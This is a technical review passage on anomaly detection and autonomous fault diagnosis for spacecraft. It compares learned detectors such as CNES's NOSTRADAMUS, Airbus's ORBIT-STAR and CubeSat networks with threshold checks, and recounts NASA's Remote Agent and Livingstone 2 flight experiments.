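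NOSTRADAMUS processes one telemetry parameter at a time. It cuts the record into windows and computes a list of features for each one, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the share of the signal's energy in each frequency band. For a parameter that records a state, such as an operating mode, the features include how often each state occurs and how often one state follows another. A standard compression step then shortens the list while keeping 95% of the information. Each window becomes a single point, and the points from healthy operation form a cloud.

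A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around that cloud. It needs no examples of faults. It measures how alike two points are with a function called a kernel, in this case:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly it falls. Using it has the same effect as a transformation φ that moves every point into a space with many more dimensions. There, the method looks for a flat surface that separates the n training points from the origin by the widest margin. It minimises

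½‖w‖² + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/(νn) − ρ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w sets the direction of the surface, ρ sets its offset from the origin, and ξᵢ is the amount by which training point i falls on the wrong side. The engineers choose ν, roughly the fraction of training points that may fall outside, because a year of real telemetry probably contains a few unnoticed faults. A new window x then gets a score:

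score(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₘk(xₘ, x) − ρ

The points x₁ to xₘ are the training points that define the boundary, and the α values are their weights. A negative score means an anomaly.

Suppose a detector uses one feature, two training points at 1 and 3 define the boundary with equal weights of ½, and γ is ½. The threshold ρ is then 0.568. A new value of 2 scores +0.04 and counts as normal, while a value of 4 scores −0.26 and raises an alarm. A value of 3.01 also raises an alarm because it scores just below zero. The boundary cannot extend past the training data, so a value slightly outside that data sets off the same alarm as one far outside it.

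### What NOSTRADAMUS found on the ground

CNES tuned the method on two faults that its existing monitoring had missed. In the first, a heater control loop normally kept a temperature between 16 and 18 °C, but the temperature began to oscillate faster and stopped reaching 18 °C, which made it even less likely than usual to cross a limit. This happened about a dozen times, starting 16 days before the temperature fell below an onboard limit and the classical layer reconfigured the spacecraft. In the second, a star tracker (a camera that works out the spacecraft's attitude from the stars) kept restarting for several days. Nobody had set a limit for restarts, and an engineer noticed them only during maintenance.

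The length of the window made a large difference. Fuertes and colleagues give these results for one continuous parameter:

| Window | Windows with a fault | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 118 | 56 | 222 |
| 10 minutes | 53 | 43 | 0 |
| 50 minutes | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of features strongly affected the number of false alarms. On a parameter that switches between two levels, like heater power, the frequency features alone caught all eight faulty windows with two false alarms. Adding the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation raised the false alarms to 51. Because the team chose its settings by looking at these same few faults, the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other kinds.

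The operators of one CNES mission then ran NOSTRADAMUS beside their existing checks on a few dozen parameters. It was too sensitive. The most erratic parameters produced up to one detection a week each, and many of the detections were false alarms. Marking a false alarm as normal and retraining did not always help, since some routine but infrequent operations kept triggering alarms.

Such rates quickly become unmanageable. Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer (2023) calculate in *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* that one false detection per parameter per year would mean about 30 a day across 10,000 parameters. CNES addressed this by scoring each window by its distance from the boundary, so that engineers could start with the strangest ones. Baron, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving AI Monitoring of Early Life Satellites Using Transfer Learning*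 that by 2023 the score ran from 0 to 100 and the software used 24-hour windows with 12 features each.

A ranked list still does not explain an alarm. An engineer who sees a limit alarm knows which rule fired, but an alarm from NOSTRADAMUS means only that a day looked different from earlier days. Fuertes and colleagues thought this could keep operators from accepting the tool, and they proposed showing each feature against its usual distribution. The problem is serious for a detector that can only report, because its alarms have no effect if nobody understands or trusts them.

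New satellites are another difficulty because the software needs about a year of telemetry to learn from. Baron and colleagues tried to make up for the missing data with data from an older, similar satellite. One of their methods splits each satellite's boundary into a shared part and a part specific to that satellite. A setting, μ, controls how much the older satellite influences the result, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (pool all the data). They chose 0.8 and consider the approach useful for roughly the first six months after launch.

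### SESAM in orbit

OPS-SAT consisted of three 10-centimetre cubes and flew from December 2019 until it re-entered the atmosphere on 22 May 2024, according to *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (2024). ESA built it as a laboratory for new software. Coelho, whose software framework had its first onboard trial there, explains that the design allowed no single point of failure, so that ground operators could always recover the satellite. This made it suitable for testing unproven fault detectors.

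CNES trained the SESAM model on the ground and uploaded it, and the satellite then ran the detection itself. Koch and colleagues describe the test as under way in 2023, as do Schlag and colleagues, who add that it covered a limited number of parameters. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports that SESAM paired a support vector machine with a clustering method that treats points far from any dense group as outliers. None of these accounts mentions the detector triggering a recovery.

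They also give no flight results and do not state the channels, the running time, or which faults were flagged or missed. CNES's own account, *SESAM* (Zaroubian, Delande and colleagues, 2023), dates from a conference 14 months before OPS-SAT re-entered, so it cannot cover the satellite's last year. Helmsauer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) add only that SESAM's goal of quick onboard detection proved difficult to achieve, and they give no reason. The window length may be part of the difficulty, since a quick detector cannot wait for 24 hours of data, and the four-minute windows in the early ground test produced four false alarms for every correct one.

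The Polish company KP Labs put a different learned detector, a neural network, on the same satellite. ESA's *On-Board Anomaly Detection From The Ops-Sat Telemetry Using Deep Learning* reports a precision of 0.929 and a recall of 0.897 on test data. ESA's summary report of the same name (2022) describes a design in which the satellite prioritizes sending telemetry that the network flags as abnormal. The detector cannot control the spacecraft's equipment, but it does slightly more than report, because it influences what operators see first. A fault it misses may reach them later than it otherwise would.

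### A laptop connected to Columbus

Airbus tested ORBIT-STAR only on the ground, using a replica of the Columbus data system on which engineers check software before it goes to the station. The test used the newest type of laptop intended for the crew, with the existing crew software running in a virtual machine (ESA, *ORBIT-STAR*, 2024). The laptop read live sensor values from the Columbus data system and sent event messages to the crew and the control centre. The same connection could also carry commands to the module, so the detector was limited to reporting by a choice about its use rather than by a physical barrier. To guarantee that it only reports, engineers would have to block the laptop's commands on the Columbus side.

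The laptop hosted two programs. One was an autoencoder that looked for anomalies. The other took the flagged channels and searched old anomaly reports and command logs for similar cases, so that a message could include some history.

The dataset had five telemetry channels and 25 anomalies and rare events of four kinds from more than ten years of operation. The team took the first labels from official anomaly reports, but had to correct the start and end times and work out which channels each event had affected. To save money, the team extracted only part of the normal telemetry. This caused extra work later, when the detector flagged unusual but harmless events and the team lacked the data to label them as such.

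In the tests, the autoencoder detected the same failures as the hard-coded checks. It also caught large drifts and irregular behaviour in one sensor of a redundant pair, which those checks could not detect. False alarms were "relatively low" when the team replayed normal telemetry. Airbus did not publish the false alarm rate or how many of the 25 events the autoencoder detected.

The drift result shows a gap in the existing checks, but a neural network may not be needed to close it. If two sensors measure the same thing, software can subtract one reading from the other and apply a limit to the difference. Airbus did not compare the autoencoder with such a rule, and the autoencoder's two main failures suggest the rule might have done better.

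### Why the autoencoder blamed both sensors

In normal operation the two sensors in a pair give nearly the same reading. The autoencoder therefore learns to store one shared value and to rebuild both readings from it. Its behaviour then comes close to taking an average. The invented temperatures below follow that simplified model, with an alarm when the error in a channel exceeds 1.5 degrees:

| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Both rebuilt as | Error in each |
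|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both healthy | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| A has drifted | 24.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| A has frozen at 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 0.3 |

When sensor A drifts by four degrees, the network reconstructs both sensors' readings at their midpoint. Each reading is then two degrees from its reconstruction, so the detector flags both sensors, although B is healthy. Because the averaging halves the error, A has to drift by more than three degrees before the alarm goes off. A 1.5-degree limit on the difference between the two readings would trigger at half that drift.

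More sensors would help identify which one is faulty. If n sensors measure the same quantity and one drifts by d, averaging leaves an error of d(n − 1)/n in the faulty channel and d/n in each of the others. With three sensors, the faulty one has twice the error of the others and stands out. With two, the errors are equal, so neither averaging nor plain subtraction can show which sensor drifted.

To tell which of two sensors is wrong, a detector needs information besides their current readings, such as each sensor's past values. Airbus expected a forecasting detector to be better at this, because its predictions would probably be wrong only for the faulty channel. But Airbus had chosen an autoencoder because it could not predict these channels' next values from their past ones.

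The third row of the table shows the second failure. Sensor A has stopped working and repeats its last value, while B varies slightly around the same temperature. The two readings still agree, so the autoencoder reconstructs them well and raises no alarm. It would raise one only if B moved more than three degrees from A's stuck value, which may never happen in a room at a steady temperature. The limit checks also pass, so neither layer detects the fault. The equipment keeps working, but nobody knows that it has no spare sensor if B fails.

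A check for missing variation would catch many of these cases, as with Astrone KI's sensors. NOSTRADAMUS would probably detect them too, because the standard deviation of a frozen signal falls to zero.

The first failure also affected ORBIT-STAR's second program, which searched the archives by channel. If the query named a healthy channel, the program could retrieve the wrong sensor's history. The search was also harder because old anomaly reports often omitted affected channels and the command logs did not record why someone had sent a command. The team added the missing channels and reasons by hand for the test.

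### What a trial without authority can measure

An alarm that flags two sensors instead of one is a nuisance to an operator, who can often tell which one has changed by looking at both plots. An automatic recovery acting on the same alarm might switch off both sensors or keep the wrong one. A detector can therefore produce useful reports for years and still be unfit to trigger automatic recovery. Its operators may not notice this, because they correct its mistakes as they read the reports.

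A trial measures how often a detector raises false alarms on real, healthy telemetry, a rate that simulated tests tend to get wrong. However, showing that false alarms are rare takes a long time. If they occur independently at a constant rate, a trial of length T without any shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3/T. Three months without a false alarm are still compatible with a rate of one a month. Showing that a detector would start fewer than one unnecessary recovery in ten years would take 30 years without a false alarm on a single satellite.

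Missed faults are even harder to measure. The ORBIT-STAR dataset has about two and a half events per year, some of them harmless, so a three-month trial would probably contain at most one. Someone also has to discover a fault by other means before it can be counted as missed.

DLR has the longest record in this group after CNES. Its ground software, ATHMoS, has checked more than 1,000 parameters of the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. Helmsauer and colleagues write that it found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, and that their main concern now is false alarms. They do not say how many anomalies there were, and they could check the software only against faults that somebody knew about.

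The detector on trial also keeps changing. Engineers relabel false alarms as normal, and ATHMoS retrains one model every night and another every week. As at CNES, relabelling does not help with very rare events. Each retraining makes the software more useful, but last year's alarm record then belongs to a different model. A mission that wanted to let the detector act would have to freeze one version and test it. DLR plans something similar for major updates. The old and new versions will run side by side on the same telemetry, and the old one will stay available as a backup after the switch.

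A report-only trial cannot test the recovery itself, but it can come closer if the software records the action it would have requested, with the time and the unit, and engineers later compare this record with what the operators did. In ORBIT-STAR, such a log would have made the double blame hard to overlook, because half of the proposed shutdowns would have turned off a healthy sensor. None of these projects describes keeping such a log.

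### The price of waiting for people

A report helps only if people can respond faster than the fault develops. CNES typically runs NOSTRADAMUS once a week on the previous seven days, so an early sign may go unseen for a week. With 16 days' warning of the heater fault, operators would still have had more than a week to act. The star tracker was out of action for several days, and a weekly run might have found the fault no sooner than the engineer who noticed it by chance. The ADAP antenna could no longer be saved after a four-hour wait for contact.

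Safe mode at least gives ground controllers time to investigate. A learned detector that only reports a fault does not interrupt operations, so the fault continues while the report is sent to a ground station and until someone reads it.

Moving a report-only detector from the ground to the satellite does little to shorten this wait. If the telemetry and the alarm come down at the same contact, software on the ground could raise the same alarm minutes later, with far more computing power. Running onboard helps if the detector can use data that the satellite records too fast to transmit, or if a crew is there to read the message, as on Columbus. Otherwise, it is mainly useful as a trial for onboard processing. As of May 2025, DLR planned such a trial with a real-time version of ATHMoS on a small satellite called CAPTn-1, with launch in 2026 and a research phase in 2027 to find out whether onboard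 processing is practical.

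## Remote Agent and Livingstone 2: earlier AI fault diagnosis flown by NASA

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent run part of a spacecraft in deep space, diagnose faults and carry out the recoveries. Five years later, NASA flew a newer version of the diagnosis software, Livingstone 2, on a satellite in Earth orbit. Engineers wrote the spacecraft models for both systems by hand, and neither system learned from data. They are relevant here because both ran above conventional fault protection and because Remote Agent stopped working in flight. People on the ground noticed the failure, but the published accounts do not report that the conventional layer reacted.

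### Diagnosis from a model

NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Remote Agent for Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the project's validation report, describes three parts. A planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis engine, the original Livingstone, worked out the hardware's state.

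Livingstone used model-based diagnosis. For each type of component, engineers listed the possible states, normal and faulty, and what the sensors should show in each. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Livingstone received a copy of every command, predicted the resulting sensor readings and compared them with the real ones. If they differed, it searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain the real readings.

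Suppose the executive turns on a camera. The switch sensor still reads "off", but a current sensor shows that the camera is drawing power. A broken switch sensor explains both readings with one fault, so Livingstone would rank it above any explanation that needs two. A limit check on the switch sensor alone would report a switch fault. Most components also had an "unknown" state, which fits any readings, so Livingstone could infer that a part had failed even if nobody had foreseen how.

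Livingstone also used the same model for recovery. It searched for the commands that would restore what the task needed with the least effort, such as resetting a device, and the executive sent them. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner, which took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

### The protection underneath

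Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches. All its messages went through a small manager program in the flight software, which could start it, stop it or kill it if something looked wrong.

The conventional fault protection stayed on, with thresholds slightly less sensitive than Remote Agent's so that Remote Agent could respond first. If Remote Agent did not resolve a fault in time, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault itself. This is one way to meet Astrone KI's timing condition that the early recovery must finish before the later one begins. The ground or fault protection could also disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. This was an informal forerunner of run-time assurance, in which a trusted component takes over from an unproven one.

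The team reasoned that, with this "safety net" in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending improper commands. They did not include failing to send a command that was due. They tested the first danger with a script that deliberately used up resources. For the second, subsystem engineers reviewed the commands recorded during test runs, and software checked them against the flight rules.

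### How the executive stopped

The experiment began on 17 May at about 11 a.m. Pacific time. Remote Agent made a plan, handled a simulated fault in the camera's switch, made a new plan, photographed asteroids for navigation and started the ion engine. The first sign of trouble, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), came at about 7 a.m. the next day, when the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as expected. The part of Remote Agent that issued commands had stopped, though other parts were still running.

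The cause was a timing error between two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct it from the code:

1. The first thread checks a counter to see whether a new event has arrived. The counter has not changed, so the thread's next step is to sleep until one does.
2. Before it goes to sleep, the second thread signals an event, which raises the counter.
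3. The first thread goes to sleep anyway, because it has already done its check. It has missed the event.
4. The second thread needs a signal from the first before it can continue, so it waits too.

Neither thread can now wake the other. The usual fix is a critical section, which keeps the computer from switching threads between the check and the sleep.

The error had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, including more than 300 hours on JPL's flight system testbed. It occurs only if the event arrives in the tiny gap between two steps, and testers do not control the order in which threads run. As in a trial for false alarms, 3,000 independent runs without the error would show only that its chance is below about 1 in 1,000 per run. The chance in flight could also have been different, because thread timing depends on what else the computer is doing.

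A model checker can find such errors because it explores every possible order of steps. Havelund and colleagues had used one on another part of the executive in 1997 and found the same error pattern. After that study, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody ran a model checker on it. After the failure, the team gave Havelund's group the source code without saying where the error was, and the group found it in a weekend.

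### Did fault protection have to act?

Fault protection apparently did not act during the halt. Bernard and colleagues report no such action and describe the spacecraft as healthy and in no apparent danger. Deep Space 1 had gone into safe mode on 6 May, but that was before the experiment began.

Conventional monitoring probably detected no fault, since the readings of a normally running ion engine stay within limits. Livingstone would not have detected one either, because the executive had never sent the command to stop and the model therefore predicted a running engine. The executive did have a task that could set a timer and stop the engine when the time ran out. The validation report does not explain why this did not help, but a task that runs inside the executive can stop when the executive does.

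The extra thrust could still have pushed the probe off course for its asteroid encounter in July, which is why the project had limited Remote Agent to 12 hours of thrust. Safeguards designed around the spacecraft's health can miss this kind of harm because the equipment is working perfectly.

The ground team had to intervene, using the low-level commands the executive could still accept to gather information before ending the run. By late that afternoon they had found the cause, and they soon had a fix, but the project did not upload it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed a six-hour run overnight, judged the error very unlikely to recur in that time, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

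The second run, on 21 May, achieved the remaining objectives. Over the whole experiment, the team simulated four faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that it responded correctly to all four. It distinguished a failed sensor from a failed device, and it handled a stuck thruster by switching to a different set of thrusters.

The second run had a different problem. A message with an important reading was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so its estimate of the ion engine's state no longer matched the real engine. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues write that resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented it, but they had considered this beyond the experiment's scope.

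### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing 1

Livingstone 2 had much less control over its spacecraft than Remote Agent. NASA uploaded it in September 2004 to Earth Observing 1, a satellite in orbit since 2000. It ran on the processor of the satellite's data recorder, alongside JPL software that planned observations and commanded the satellite. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that Livingstone 2's model covered two cameras and the recorder. The model left out attitude control, whose readings vary continuously, because Livingstone 2 could reason only about distinct states such as "open" and "closed".

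Livingstone 2 could only send its diagnoses to the ground. Connecting them to the planning software so that the satellite could recover by itself remained future work. The satellite's conventional monitors worked independently of Livingstone 2. When a reading was out of limits three times in a row, the main computer sent a message. If the reading passed a second, more serious limit, the computer started a scripted recovery. The power electronics had their own monitors with looser limits, in case the first set failed to act.

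The team tested Livingstone 2 in orbit by altering as little telemetry as possible during normal imaging. In one test, a sensor indicated that a camera's cover had not opened fully. Livingstone 2 produced two possible explanations, that the sensor had failed or that the cover was stuck partway. When the satellite later closed the cover, another sensor confirmed that it was fully closed. Livingstone 2 therefore ruled out a stuck cover, leaving sensor failure as the explanation. ORBIT-STAR's autoencoder, by comparison, attributed the fault to both sensors of a pair when one drifted.

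Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that Livingstone 2 passed 16 of its 17 tests, two of which contained no fault. The team had expected trouble with the other test because the telemetry was delayed. In ground tests, the satellite switched a camera's data gate on and then off before the first reading arrived, so there was no evidence that the first command had failed.

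It also ran for a total of 143 days without injected faults, during which the satellite took about 15 sets of images a day. No real fault occurred in the equipment it monitored, so the flight could not show whether it would have caught one. There were two episodes of false alarms, both caused by its inputs:

- In the first, the recorder's readings changed because the satellite was sending data to the ground. Livingstone 2 received the readings but not the commands that explained them.
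- In the second, the processor was fully loaded, and the notice of a command arrived after the reading that the command had caused. The log entries are about 0.3 seconds apart. From Livingstone 2's inputs, a mechanism appeared to have gained power without a command.

The second episode came at the end of the longest run, which lasted 55 days, although Hayden and colleagues describe that run in their conclusion as free of false alarms. Learned detectors that depend on the timing between commands and readings could fail in the same way. A larger model would not help, but checking the age and order of incoming data might.

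Model-based diagnosis did not become standard for protecting spacecraft. Kurien and R-Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, write that its operational benefits had fallen short of their expectations. Some later work gave it an advisory role. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a NASA system that could recognise about 3,500 kinds of failure in the Orion crew capsule. Engineers tried it on data from Orion's first test flight, and flight controllers judged that it would help them understand failures faster. JPL proposed using another diagnosis tool, MONSID, to analyse mission data on the ground, and possibly running it on board in "shadow mode".

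### Why a halt needs its own check

Remote Agent's two failures require different safeguards. When it lost a reading, it kept estimating the engine's state, and the team could compare that estimate with the real engine. The team had no new output to check after the executive stopped, and the spacecraft stayed in the last state it had been told to enter.

Limit checks respond to halted software only if the spacecraft then drifts out of limits. On Earth Observing 1, if the first set of power monitors did nothing, the battery would keep draining until it reached the second set's looser limit. A learned detector may halt without causing any such drift, for example if an Astrone KI flag is stuck at 0.

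Remote Agent already had the obvious remedy, a sign-of-life signal, which software sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Its components sent "I'm still alive" messages, and the telemetry still showed it as otherwise healthy while the executive was blocked. Bernard and colleagues do not say which threads sent the messages. In general, a thread that only sends them can keep running after the thread doing the real work has stopped.

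The signal therefore has to come from the work itself, which is fairly easy for a learned detector because it produces results at a steady rate. A counter that advances only with each new result would work, though Astrone KI lacks one. A monitor that reacted to the third missing result from Huld's detector for Hera would detect a halt within about half an hour, which is soon enough for a fault as slow as bearing wear.

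An executive is harder to monitor because it may correctly do nothing for hours while an engine runs. A deadline for each task is a better check. Remote Agent's plans already gave time ranges for tasks, and one of the team's ground displays could mark a task as overdue. An independent program on board could have stored the latest time for stopping the engine and sent the stop command if Remote Agent had not done so by then.

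Livingstone 2 sent its sign-of-life signal to the ground in a separate telemetry packet, but contacts were about three hours apart. That delay was acceptable because the software only reported its findings. A detector that can start recoveries should send the signal directly to the main computer, so that the computer can report when the detector halts and stop relying on its last output. The computer would still need a separate test for results that arrive on time but are wrong, like those from ADAP's antenna detector.

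## CubeSats: fixed rules and a small learned model on one processor

A CubeSat is a small satellite made of standard 10-centimetre cubes. *LighTellite* (Ben Siman Tov, Grolman and colleagues) describes CubeSats as the most widely deployed class of small satellite, with severe limits on energy, memory and computing. ADAP's evaluation board drew about 5 watts at its peak, more than the solar cells of a one-cube satellite typically supply. Many CubeSats therefore have no separate coprocessor like ADAP's, and a learned detector has to run on the computer that also controls the satellite. CubeSat builders also rely on commercial chips, whose memory typically has no error correction, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026). Radiation can therefore change the program's data without being detected.

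### Rules first, then a random forest

Kuttybayeva, Zhamalova and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a hybrid onboard diagnostic architecture with lightweight machine learning*, designed a detector for these conditions. It is a single program that monitors the power system, the onboard computer, the radio link and the sensors. In each cycle, it works through five steps:

1. It collects the latest telemetry, scales each value to its normal range, filters out noise and removes isolated outliers.
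2. It calculates features over a short window, such as the moving average, the rate of change, the variance and the correlation between selected channels.
3. Fixed rules compare the scaled values and some of the features with thresholds, and output 0 or 1.
4. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, outputs the probability of a fault.
5. A fusion step turns the two outputs into one decision.

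The team describes the rules and the forest as parallel because neither uses the other's result. They must still run one at a time on a single processor core, and the team lists the rules first.

The fusion step calculates a score s from the rules' output r and the forest's probability p:

s = α · r + (1 − α) · p

The program raises an alarm if s reaches a threshold τ. Rules for critical conditions are an exception, because they raise an alarm whatever the score. For everything else, α and τ determine whether the rules or the forest decide. The team chose both values by experiment but did not publish them, and they make a large difference:

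| α | τ | If only the rules report a fault | If only the forest suspects a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Alarm | Alarm if p is at least 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Alarm if p is at least 0.17 | Alarm if p is at least 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Alarm if p is at least 0.5 | No alarm |

Kuttybayeva and colleagues write that the hybrid does not have to wait for a value to cross a threshold. The forest must therefore be able to raise an alarm alone, as in the first two rows. The exception for critical rules stops the forest from cancelling a critical alarm, but nothing stops it from raising a false one. The team tested only detection, so it is unclear what recovery such an alarm would start.

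### What the hybrid achieved

The team ran the program on an ARM Cortex-M, a type of small, low-power processor. A simulator supplied the telemetry and the faults, which included low battery voltage, overheating, processor overload, lost radio packets and sensor drift. The team compared the hybrid with each of its two parts:

| Measure | Rules only | Random forest only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
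| Accuracy | 71% | 88% | 94% |
| Average detection delay | 120 ms | 95 ms | 83 ms |
| Accuracy at the highest noise level | 43% | 65% | 80% |

The hybrid used 17.6% of the processor's time and 58 kilobytes of memory, which many CubeSat computers could provide.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the team did not report the size of the dataset or separate figures for missed faults and false alarms. If half of the samples were healthy, an accuracy of 94% could mean that the hybrid missed 12% of faults and raised no false alarms. It could also mean that the hybrid caught every fault but raised false alarms on 12% of healthy samples, which would make it unfit to start a recovery.

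A slow drift normally takes much longer than 120 milliseconds to reach a limit, so either the simulated drifts were very fast or the average delay leaves out faults that the rules never detected.

The rules may also have been a weak baseline. At the highest noise level they were right 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The study does not mention persistency, which might have prevented some of these errors. The results support combining rules with a learned model, but they probably overstate the gain over a well-tuned classical layer.

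### A test that thresholds mostly won

Crotti and Colagrossi (2025), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems*, gave thresholds a better chance against learned detectors. They simulated a small satellite with a gyroscope, a Sun sensor, a magnetometer and an actuator, and injected six kinds of fault into the signals. Their threshold detector tracked each signal's mean and variance over 20 seconds. High variance indicated an anomaly, and variance near zero indicated a stuck signal, or lost data if the value was also zero. Four support vector machines and five small neural networks served as the learned detectors, and each used 26 features from the same 20 seconds.

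The thresholds and the learned detectors all sorted signals into four classes: normal, anomalous, stuck and missing. The thresholds classified about 93.75% of signals correctly for every sensor. The learned detectors scored between 73.1% and 97%, and the thresholds did better in 87 of 99 comparisons. Each learned score comes from only about 67 signals, so a single signal changes it by 1.5 percentage points, but the thresholds' overall advantage is clear.

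The test favoured the thresholds because Crotti and Colagrossi had tuned them by hand for each sensor and type of manoeuvre, and knew which faults they would inject. The thresholds still missed the slow drifts, which barely change a signal's variance.

Crotti and Colagrossi conclude that learned detectors should complement classical methods rather than replace them, and they demonstrate two ways to combine them. In one, the thresholds run first and start a neural network only after they detect an anomaly. The network then identifies the type of fault. It and the other classifiers were correct in at least 95.8% of test cases. In the demonstration, the thresholds flagged a noisy magnetometer almost immediately. The network first classified the fault as spikes, then settled on the correct type two seconds later. Running the thresholds first saves computing time and cannot add false alarms, but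 the network never examines a fault that the thresholds miss.

The other arrangement addresses that gap with a network that runs all the time and monitors the satellite's estimated rotation for signs of a drifting actuator. The network raised an alarm within seconds, while the threshold detector reacted only when the drift ended.

Crotti and Colagrossi also present the neural networks as faster. In a 100-second simulation, the threshold checks for one sensor took about 0.4 seconds of computing time and a network took about 0.004 seconds, but the network ran only about once a second. If the threshold checks ran at each of the simulation's 10,000 steps, a single run of either method took roughly 40 microseconds, and the network used less time only because it ran less often.

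### A test that a small network won

Thresholds did much worse in *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* (2026), a preprint from June. (ADCS stands for attitude determination and control system.) The team simulated a one-cube satellite that uses magnetic coils to stop itself from tumbling. They injected 16,590 faults into 15 sensor and actuator channels and compared several detectors:

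| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance threshold | 74.4% | 86.5% | 54.0% | under 10 KB |
| Adaptive variance threshold | 81.8% | 80.3% | 71.4% | under 10 KB |
| Decision tree | 84.9% | 80% | 69% | 16 KB |
| Random forest | 86.0% | 80% | 74% | 674 KB |
| Small convolutional network | 94.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 15 KB |

The preprint reports the plain variance threshold's recall as 66.7% in the text but 54.0% in the table. The adaptive threshold had about the same precision and recall as the decision tree and the random forest, so a learned model is not always better than a good rule. The convolutional network, with only 665 parameters, was clearly better than all of them. Its input is a wavelet transform of the last two seconds of data, which emphasizes sudden changes.

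The faults probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Those in the preprint lasted at most two seconds and often stayed within the range of normal tumbling. Crotti and Colagrossi tested longer faults and used thresholds suited to each manoeuvre. Thresholds therefore seem to work well for long, distinct faults in predictable conditions, while a network can do much better on short, weak ones.

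In the master's thesis *Fault Tolerance in CubeSat Attitude Determination*, Jeuken (2026) also found that learned detectors performed significantly better than thresholds on attitude sensors. Conventional tests had particular trouble with gradual and subtle faults.

The convolutional network is still not ready to start recoveries. Its scores imply that it flags about 5% of healthy windows, which at ten windows a second means a false alarm roughly every two seconds. The rate on a healthy satellite may be lower, because the team labelled a window as healthy if its last sample was healthy, even when a fault had just ended. Persistency would filter out some of the false alarms, but also many of the short faults that give the network its advantage.

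### How much memory a CubeSat has

Memory limits affected the preprint's design. After the first network detects a fault, a second model identifies the faulty channel. The best candidate for the second model found 80% of the faulty channels but needed 517 kilobytes, so the team chose a set of simple logistic regressions that finds 68% and takes up 2 kilobytes.

The complete system, including the attitude controller, used 85 of the chip's 128 kilobytes of working memory and 356 of its 512 kilobytes of flash storage. The preprint gives these as 34% and 30%, but those are the shares left free.

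Goetze and colleagues assumed a much larger CubeSat computer, with 16 megabytes of working memory. On real telemetry from one ESA mission, they tested forecasting, direct classification and image classification, which first turns the telemetry into pictures. They then searched for smaller versions of each network:

| Method | Score before | Score after | Anomalies detected before | Anomalies detected after | Memory after | Share of 16 MB |
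|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 92.7% | 88.8% | 72.3% | 61.6% | 59 KB | 0.36% |
| Direct classification | 72.4% | 48.5% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 122 KB | 0.74% |
| Image classification | 48.6% | 70.1% | 43.1% | 32.3% | 1,024 KB | 6.25% |

Like the score for Astrone KI, this score combines precision and recall with extra weight on precision, but it counts whole anomalies instead of samples or recoveries. The smaller forecasting model kept 96% of its score even though it missed nearly four in ten anomalies, because it raised almost no false alarms. Direct classification kept only two-thirds of its score. Image classification scored higher because its precision rose from 50% to 99%, although it detected fewer anomalies.

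These memory shares depend heavily on the computer. On the preprint's chip, the forecasting model would use 46% of the working memory and direct classification 95%, while image classification would need eight times what the chip has. Even without the preprint's own detector, the forecasting model would not quite fit beside the attitude controller. The figures are estimates from a profiling tool and exclude the software that sets the forecasting method's alarm threshold.

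### Flipped bits in a network's weights

A high-energy particle leaves a trail of electric charge as it passes through a memory chip. If enough charge collects in one memory cell, the stored bit flips. If that bit belongs to one of a network's weights, every later calculation with that weight uses the wrong value until the computer reloads the correct one.

The damage depends on which bit flips. If a quantized network stores a weight of 20 as the eight bits 00010100, flipping the last bit changes the weight to 21, flipping the second changes it to 84, and flipping the first, which holds the sign, changes it to −108. In Ma and Bloom's simulations, the sign bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage from single flips, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six for 12.8%. Quantization removes the worst errors, because a single flip in an unquantized network can multiply a weight by an enormous factor.

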